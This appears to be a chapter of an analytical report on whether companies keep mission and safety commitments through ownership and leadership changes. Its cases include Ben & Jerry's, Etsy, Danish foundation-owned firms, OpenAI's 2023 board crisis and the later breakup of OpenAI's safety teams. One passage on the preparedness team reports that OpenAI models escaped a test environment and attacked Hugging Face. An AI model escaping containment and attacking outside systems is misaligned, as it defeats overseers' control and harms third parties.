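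The arrangement lasted for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, which exposed Unilever to boycotts and to American state laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel. New Jersey and other states sold their Unilever holdings. Han reports in *A liberal Brooklyn food co-op boycotts Israeli products* that in November 2026 New Jersey was also considering selling its shares in the brand's next owner. The state's pension fund held only about $3.7 million of those shares, so the direct loss would be small.

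In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local licensee who would keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, and the two sides settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements about the war in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed planned criticism of President Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

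Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years, saying that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone. He had no board seat and no power to block anything, so his resignation was a protest. Three months later Unilever separated its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept a 19.9% stake.

Magnum then changed the board. The chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her position in December. By 1 January 2026 Magnum had removed the independent directors, leaving the chief executive and one director whom Unilever had appointed. Magnum said it had not dismissed anyone, because the directors had become "ineligible", some by exceeding term limits and others through alleged misconduct. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which distributes the company's charitable contributions, said Magnum had also stopped funding it. In March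 a court allowed the foundation to join the lawsuit (Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum called its changes standard corporate governance that complied with the merger agreement, and said it was committed to continuing the funding.

The case depended on who could enforce the merger agreement. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave the independent directors and the foundation no right to sue on behalf of the company, including over the appointment and removal of directors. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over money Unilever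 allegedly failed to pay under the 2022 settlement.

Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and a plan to replace its foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, and that the question was whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A Ben & Jerry's spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement and that the company's progressive values had not changed.

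Apart from its reading of the contract, Magnum can argue that directors who choose their own successors and serve without limit can become unaccountable, and that such a board may protect its members as well as the mission. Magnum has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. No court has decided which account is right. Even if Magnum's is, Magnum wrote the new eligibility rules and applied them to the board that was supposed to restrain it.

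By late October 2026 the board had five independent members. Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a deal to move Ben & Jerry's into an employee stock-ownership plan, which holds a company's shares on behalf of its workers (Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*). Magnum would have to agree, and it said the brand was not for sale. Cohen said all he could do was try to raise more public pressure on Magnum to sell (Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer*).

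The independent board was the strongest protection in these four cases. It had a contract behind it, its own directors, and enough money and determination to go to court. It also outlasted the founders' control by two decades, which suggests that a promise can survive a change of leaders if someone else has the job of defending it. But the board never had an owner's votes. When the owner changed its mind, the directors had to ask a judge to enforce the agreement, and the judge found that it did not let them sue on the company's behalf.

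### Etsy: a promise with an expiry date

Etsy opened in 2005 as a website where people sell handmade goods. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. This private certification is separate from the public benefit corporation, which is a legal form. Etsy's founder, Rob Kalin, had already lost the job of chief executive, and his hired successor, Chad Dickerson, obtained the certification.

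Etsy listed on the stock market in April 2015 at $16 a share, but its shares soon fell well below that price. The company was still growing, but so were its costs, and critics pointed to generous benefits and a large office in Brooklyn. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of the shares, pressed the board to cut spending and consider selling the company. In May 2017 the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, a director who had run other internet businesses. Larger investment firms disclosed stakes within days. By the end of June Etsy had announced cuts of more than a fifth of its staff, and Silverman closed the team that oversaw its social and environmental work.

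B Lab required certified companies incorporated in Delaware, including Etsy, to become public benefit corporations by a set deadline. Etsy would have had to ask shareholders to approve the new legal form only months after some of them had demanded more profit. In November 2017, its new management declined to convert and let the certification lapse.

Etsy's sales and share price then rose strongly, partly because the pandemic sent shoppers online, and by early 2021 a share cost more than $200. Silverman argued that good intentions had not produced enough results, and that a healthier business could do more for its sellers. Those who wanted stricter management could fairly claim that it had worked. The company also kept some of its environmental aims, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. But while Etsy kept the goals that fitted its business plan,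 it dropped the one that would have given directors a legal duty to weigh other interests against those of shareholders.

Of the four cases, Etsy best fits the theory of replacement. Under pressure from investors, the board replaced Dickerson, and the commitment ended within seven months. But Dickerson might have faced the same choice about the company's legal form, with the same shareholders, if he had stayed, and he had not converted the company in the two years since its listing.

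### Companies that foundations control

In northern Europe, some large companies have kept the same controlling owner for generations. Their founders or heirs gave the controlling votes to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit with no owners. Its charter usually requires it to keep control of the company and spend its share of the profits on charity.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it still holds a majority of Carlsberg's votes. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has given up their voting rights. A separate trust holds about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital, so the people who control Bosch gain very little personally from its profits.

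Foundations that hold most of a company's votes avoid the takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described. They can block a bid by refusing it, and their charters often forbid them to sell control.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. Denmark has more than a thousand of them, including several of its largest companies. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners much less often than other companies, replaced managers less often, borrowed more cautiously and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite related research showing that about 60% of these companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others.

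Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as others in accounting profits, share returns and market value, though economists might expect a company without profit-seeking owners to become wasteful. Herrmann and Franke (2002) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany did no worse than others. Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies and found better results where the foundation kept some distance from the company, for example by having different people on the two boards. They argued that a separate foundation board judges the managers more objectively. Their findings concern financial supervision and leave open whether distance also helps a foundation enforce a social promise.

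The survival figure exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, because founders don't give new and failing companies to foundations. Suppose every company, whoever owns it, has a 6% chance of closing in each of its first ten years and a 2% chance in each later year. About 29% of new companies (0.94¹⁰ × 0.98³⁰) would still be open after 40 years. If foundations took over only companies that were already ten years old, about 45% of those companies (0.98⁴⁰) would survive the next 40 years, even though ownership made no difference. This selection could explain part of the gap between 60% and 10%, so a fair test has to compare companies of similar age, size and industry.

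Some of the other findings need the same caution. A founder who hands control to a foundation probably already cared about continuity, and may have hired managers who did too. Ownership is also stable partly by definition, since many of these foundations are legally required to remain owners. Denmark and Germany have tax rules and public supervision that suit foundations, while American tax law generally stops a private foundation from owning more than 20% of a business.

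Most of these founders promised to keep the company independent and to give money away, but not to limit what it sold. The Augustinus Foundation, a Danish charity that supports the arts and science, is a large owner in the cigar and pipe-tobacco business through its holding company. It can keep its charitable promise while its company sells a harmful product. A foundation protects the purpose written in its charter, so its record on continuity cannot show how well it would enforce a promise to delay a product.

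### Why these companies did not face a race like the one in AI

Most foundation-owned companies grew over decades from their own profits. Carlsberg did not have to raise billions of dollars every year to stay in business, and a rival's better beer would not have made its own worthless. Their founders could give away the controlling votes because they no longer needed to offer them to investors. When Carlsberg did need outside capital, it had to loosen its arrangements. In 2007 its foundation changed its charter so that it still had to keep a majority of the votes but no longer a majority of the shares. The next year Carlsberg made its largest acquisition, buying part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

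Novo Nordisk has since faced something closer to a race. It led the market for new weight-loss drugs, then lost ground in the United States to Eli Lilly, and its share price fell by more than half. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. In October the chair and six other directors said they would leave too, because the foundation wanted to change the board faster and more extensively than they did. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over the board. The foundation is a nonprofit and its control of the company was secure, but it still replaced the company's leaders quickly for commercial reasons.

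These events show that a controlling foundation can also come under competitive pressure, and that protecting the owner does not protect the chief executive. They do not show that the foundation abandoned its purpose, which includes keeping the company strong. Competition did not tempt Novo to skip safety trials, because the law requires them of every drug company that wants to sell in the same markets, including Eli Lilly. The foundation did not have to choose between a careful company and a successful one, so nobody knows which it would have chosen.

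### What separated the promises that lasted

The foundation-owned companies differ most clearly from the other four in that a body that could not sell its votes held a secure majority of them. Google owned DeepMind, and Unilever and then Magnum owned Ben & Jerry's, so the people defending the promise had to persuade the owner or sue it. Etsy's shareholders could side with whoever offered a higher share price. Voting control would not have protected Inflection, because its most valuable asset was a group of people who could leave. An AI company also needs protection against such departures, and none of the foundations offers a model for that.

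The right to enforce a promise mattered almost as much as voting control. A contract can work without that control if it specifies who may sue and what they may ask for. Cohen and Greenfield's agreement created a board to defend the mission but, on Castel's reading, did not let its directors sue in the company's name when the owner changed the board. The 2014 DeepMind terms were secret, which also kept employees, customers and journalists from objecting to a breach.

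Cost explains much of when companies abandoned their stated values. Unilever tolerated the independent board until one of the board's decisions led American states to sell their Unilever shares. DeepMind could give away protein structures because that cost Google little, but Google kept its right to control the technology. The Danish foundations' promises rarely cost their companies sales. A promise may therefore last 20 years only because it was never expensive to keep. AI safety commitments are most expensive when they are needed.

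Who led a company was a poorer guide to what happened to its stated values. DeepMind lost its independence under its founder, while Ben & Jerry's kept its mission for two decades under managers whom Unilever had a say in choosing. Only Etsy closely followed the expected sequence of pressure, replacement and a broken commitment. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample, because reporters are more likely to cover lawsuits and dismissals than a new owner who quietly keeps an expensive promise.

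## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and takes him back, 2023

Unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who could not vote as owners, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of its company. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

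### The capped-profit company

OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 so that it could raise money and offer employees something like shares. It called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors agreed in advance to a limit on their earnings, and anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower limits.

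The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive. The directors owed investors no duty to make money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the 2018 charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The company could reinvest all its income in research and never make a profit.

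By 2023 the limits on investors' returns were lower, but the nonprofit had to wait longer for its share. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion before it had paid everyone what it owed them. Microsoft would get $92 billion of that, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested, and the nonprofit about $6 billion, or 2.2% (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit would receive the remaining profits only after that, and from 2025 the amounts owed to investors would grow by 20% a year.

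### From 17 to 22 November

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk owned a competing AI business, and his lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest. The jury rejected the claims after two hours because Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on their merits (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The witnesses testified under oath, but no court has decided whose account is right.

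OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way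 to make them disappear" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving. Sutskever and the three independent directors had voted for it. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his other job. He resigned that day, and three more people then left, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)).

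Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning. By Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

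According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He opposed it, while the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister and co-founder, Daniela, joined a call, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

Murati, the interim chief executive, had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but over the weekend she was in contact with Altman about his possible return. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who had said publicly that he wanted to slow AI progress significantly. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

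On Monday 20 November, employees circulated a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 staff signed it, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he wanted to stop the company from being destroyed, and called switching sides "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra).

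The 750 people who signed may have done so for different reasons. Many had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion (SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*), and the sale would not happen if the company collapsed. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

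The board agreed to rehire Altman late on 21 November, California time. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors.

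Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*), but he acknowledged messages in which he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors.

### Legal control and practical control

The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and an outside law firm later confirmed this in a review. But they did not control most of what made OpenAI valuable.

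| Resource | What the board could decide | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's job | Who held it | Altman could work for a competitor |
| Staff | Who ran the company they worked for | Employees could resign and move together |
| Models and code | How OpenAI used them | Microsoft could use and sell the same technology under its licence |
| Computing power | How to use what Microsoft supplied | Microsoft could favour its own teams |
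| New investment | Whether to accept it | Investors could refuse to provide it |

California generally does not enforce non-compete agreements, so OpenAI could not have stopped its researchers from joining Microsoft. Employees who leave a company one at a time usually have to find new jobs and give up shares they cannot yet sell. Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk and let the staff move as a group.

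If all 750 had left, about 20 people would have remained at OpenAI. The nonprofit would still have controlled a company that owned GPT-4, its most advanced model, along with ChatGPT and its customer contracts. But Microsoft had a licence to the same technology, and it would also have had the people who knew how to improve it. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told an interviewer at the time (The American Bazaar). He said in court that he was trying to reassure customers that their products would keep working. Microsoft's early agreements had given it no rights to AGI, but that did not help the board because nobody had built AGI.

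The nonprofit's financial claim would have been nearly worthless too. It would receive the remaining profits only after OpenAI had made $275 billion, more than three times the company's valuation in the pending share sale, and twenty people with an ageing model could not have earned that much. Microsoft estimated that hiring Altman, his leadership team and the rest of the staff would cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, while Atkins reports an offer of up to $29 billion. Either sum is roughly a third of that valuation, and at least $33 million for each of the 750 people who signed.

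The directors might still have judged that an empty company served the mission if its collapse had slowed down a technology they thought dangerous. SemiAnalysis estimated that Altman and Brockman would have lost more than a year by founding a start-up from scratch, but at Microsoft they would have had money, computers and a licence from the beginning. Refusing to rehire Altman would then have moved the same work to a company with no charter and no nonprofit board. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, because it made the employees' threat much more believable.

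Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the letter would have left, since signing was easier than changing jobs. Microsoft also had reasons to want a settlement. It had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI, and Nadella had worried in a 2022 email that Microsoft could become the next IBM, a company it had overtaken (GeekWire). The directors might have been able to use Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI to negotiate, but they had not spoken to Nadella before the vote, and he said he couldn't get a clear explanation from them afterwards.

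Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience for what he called a rushed process. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had prepared a longer explanation, chosen a permanent successor and reached an agreement with its main supplier. But this would have required telling more people, any of whom might have told Altman, and the directors believed he would stop them if he found out. Keeping the plan secret allowed them to win the vote but left them with few allies afterward.

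### The review of March 2024

Taylor and Summers led a special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024)).

According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately described its decision and reasons in its announcement. But WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The old directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and had not expected to destabilise the company. They had removed him because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what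 it had told investors, customers and business partners (OpenAI). The new directors concluded unanimously that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

The committee and the board made that last judgement, having joined a company that already depended on Altman's return. Their summary also answers a narrower accusation than the old directors had made. The old directors had complained that Altman misled the board, but the summary's list of statements that caused no concern leaves out statements to the board. On that point the review supports the old directors, at least to the extent that they had honestly described why they acted.

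### Whether the dismissal concerned safety or candour

The directors' accounts fit the official reason. In video testimony, Toner said the dismissal had no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT to the public. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

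Some of the evidence also concerns safety. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". McCauley told the jury that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had approved launching GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's safety board (The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*). Schizer said that no nonprofit board could accept this if it was true (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). McCauley added that the directors increasingly doubted whether they were overseeing the company, just when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher" (Piedmont Exedra).

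The evidence for the GPT-4 Turbo allegation is weaker than it first appears. Sutskever got his information from Murati. In his deposition he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not spoken to the lawyer involved or to several other people named in the memo, and he said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

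Altman rejected the accusations, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication. A struggle over board seats may also have played a part. Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her from the board. McCauley said that Altman misled another director by claiming that she, McCauley, wanted Toner removed (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). If McCauley is right, this is another example of the dishonesty that the directors complained about, but it also means that Toner had a personal reason to want Altman gone.

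Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, described Sutskever as waiting for the right moment to replace Altman. Sutskever confirmed this under oath but disagreed with her claim that he had expected employees to cheer. He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

Doubts about Altman's candour are better supported than safety concerns as the immediate motive for the dismissal, but safety helps explain why candour mattered so much to these directors. They were part-time, some did not live near the company, and they depended on the chief executive to tell them what it was building and testing. A board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot check whether the company is keeping a safety commitment, even if no dangerous product has been released. Neither the board's announcement nor the published summary of the review identifies a product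 that the directors wanted to delay and Altman insisted on releasing. The case is therefore poor evidence that he would refuse to delay a product to keep a particular promise.

### A founder stayed and the mission's guardians left

At OpenAI, the investors and most of the staff wanted the founder back, and the people who lost their seats were directors whose job was to put the mission first. This differs from the theory that competition replaces safety-minded leaders, which predicts that investors will push out a founder who takes the mission seriously. Toner's remark about destroying the company suggests she would have accepted an enormous commercial loss. As an independent director, she held no shares and would not have lost money herself, which is the reason for giving such decisions to independent directors.

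Their replacements partly fit the theory. Nadella said he had "proposed mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". When a major investor can veto candidates for a nonprofit's board, safety-minded directors may become rarer even if nobody intends it. But D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, and the new board created a committee on the mission and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

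The same events are also evidence against protecting founders from dismissal. If Altman had held a majority of the votes, as some technology founders do, the directors could not have dismissed him at all. Keeping a founder in charge protects the mission only if that founder is defending it, and in November 2023 Altman and Sutskever, both founders, disagreed about who was defending it.

The outcome can also be read more favourably. The directors had checked little of their evidence, explained almost nothing and risked the jobs of about 770 people. The employees, some of them worried about safety themselves, may have been the only check on a board that answered to nobody. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal (Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*). Although her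 legal duty was to the nonprofit's purpose rather than to shareholders, a director can serve that purpose badly.

Altman also called the episode a governance failure, though he kept his job. He said in a podcast interview that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work" (California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). In 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that profit pressure would make companies' self-regulation unenforceable and that governments had to play an active role (Time). Their own attempt at enforcement had failed, so they had reason to blame the system rather than their preparation. By then several of OpenAI's safety leaders had left, and in 2025 the company replaced its capped-profit design with an ordinary share structure.

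## The loss of safety leaders below the chief executive

People below the chief executive run safety tests, write up the results, and decide how long testing lasts and whether a worrying result reaches the board. A company can replace these people or reduce their authority while its chief executive and published promises stay the same. OpenAI has a long record of such changes, most of them after Altman's return in November 2023.

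If a testing team finds a problem a week before a launch, a team head who reports to the chief executive can argue for a delay directly. If she reports to the head of research, she must first persuade someone whose own success depends on the launch, and the chief executive may never hear about the problem if she fails. But testers who work alongside researchers learn about a new model months earlier, when its designers can still change it easily. OpenAI has given this reason for several of its reorganisations.

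### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, also left, and they founded Anthropic with several colleagues. OpenAI announced the split in friendly terms and said the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Dario Amodei has since denied that he left because of Microsoft's investment. He has said he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop the technology and preferred pursuing his own vision to arguing with theirs.

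OpenAI lost people who might have led its safety work for years, and they became its main competitors. It still made new commitments, including, two and a half years later, one of its most expensive safety promises.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to learn how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

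Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was acquiring computers quickly. If its total capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal only 2% of the new total. OpenAI published neither the starting amount nor a schedule, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise. The team never received its promised share, and Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

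Leike and Sutskever both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said his long disagreement with its leaders over priorities had reached "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever criticised nobody and said he trusted OpenAI to build safe AGI. A month later he announced a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

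OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend. In August he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research and was confident that his old teams would "continue to thrive" without him (Fortune (2024)).

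Sutskever and Leike still led the team when OpenAI failed to deliver the promised computing power, so their departure cannot have caused the failure. Even Sutskever, a co-founder, could not make the company keep its promise. After they left, no team remained to ask for the computing power.

### The teams that OpenAI divided up

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. He resigned in October 2024, after more than six years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left partly because the company restricted what he could publish. OpenAI moved the rest of his team to other departments.

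The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, measures whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post within nine months to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare project, because he wanted to build things again. OpenAI said it had put all safety governance under a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, and had spread the team's work across several other teams.

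In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, about ten months after Candela stepped down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, OpenAI had just disclosed a "high" cybersecurity risk rating for a new coding model, so testing had evidently continued in the meantime.

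The status of OpenAI's preparedness team became unclear again that summer. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)). Senior staff in separate teams had reportedly taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before a stock-market listing. On 18 August OpenAI denied disbanding the team and admitted to only one change of leadership (Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*).

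Both accounts could be partly true, because a team can keep its name and some of its staff while people elsewhere judge each kind of risk. In that case, it matters whether anyone still has to weigh all the risks together before a launch, and OpenAI's denial did not make that clear.

OpenAI also ended its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, on the same day that Mira Murati resigned as chief technology officer. The team did different work from Superalignment, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. Mission Alignment explained OpenAI's purpose to employees and the public, and checked that the company's internal operations matched that purpose (Data Phoenix).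 Closing it therefore reduced internal scrutiny of the company more than it reduced safety testing.

OpenAI called the disbanding of its Mission Alignment team routine and said that the staff would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say where (Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*). Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, said its research was "wrapping up" (Tech Brew's *One exit after another*). He became the company's chief futurist, assigned to study how AI will change the world, and announced in July that he was leaving.

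| Team | Main task | What OpenAI did | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI more intelligent than people | Dissolved it in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on preparation for AGI | Broke it up in October 2024 | Other departments |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission and checking the company against it | Dissolved it in early 2026 | Similar work in teams that OpenAI did not name |
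| Preparedness | Measuring catastrophic risks | Reportedly disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Reportedly, senior staff in several existing teams |

Safety work continues when it moves to another team, and specialists may do it just as well there. But they report to new managers with other priorities, and outsiders can no longer easily tell how many people are doing the work or who is responsible for it.

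### Safety under the research department

In one respect, oversight at OpenAI became more independent during these years. In May 2024, shortly after Leike's resignation, the company created a Safety and Security Committee to review its safety decisions and made Altman a member. He left the committee that September (Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a director of OpenAI, became its chair.

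Safety staff moved closer to the research managers. Mark Chen became chief research officer in March 2025, with the job of pushing "the frontier in capability and safety" (Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*). In March 2026 Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale" (The Information).

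In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had held the post since 2024, when Lilian Weng left. She later joined Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Chen wrote to employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to Wired's Maxwell Zeff, Chen said that OpenAI was training models faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

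Chen's explanation is plausible. It also describes the pressure that worries the company's critics, because shorter release cycles leave less time to find and fix problems. The critics argue that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay or stop a product (The Next Web). Glaese had been head of alignment, so she may well take safety concerns seriously. But because Altman has given up direct oversight, a disagreement between safety and research now goes first to managers who are responsible for both.

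Greg Brockman's authority grew over the same months. In March 2026 he spent most of his time writing code, according to an organisation chart from The Information. He took charge of products when Fidji Simo went on medical leave in April, and of selling them when she stepped down in July. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to "special projects" in April (The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*). Lightcap and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, announced their departures in August.

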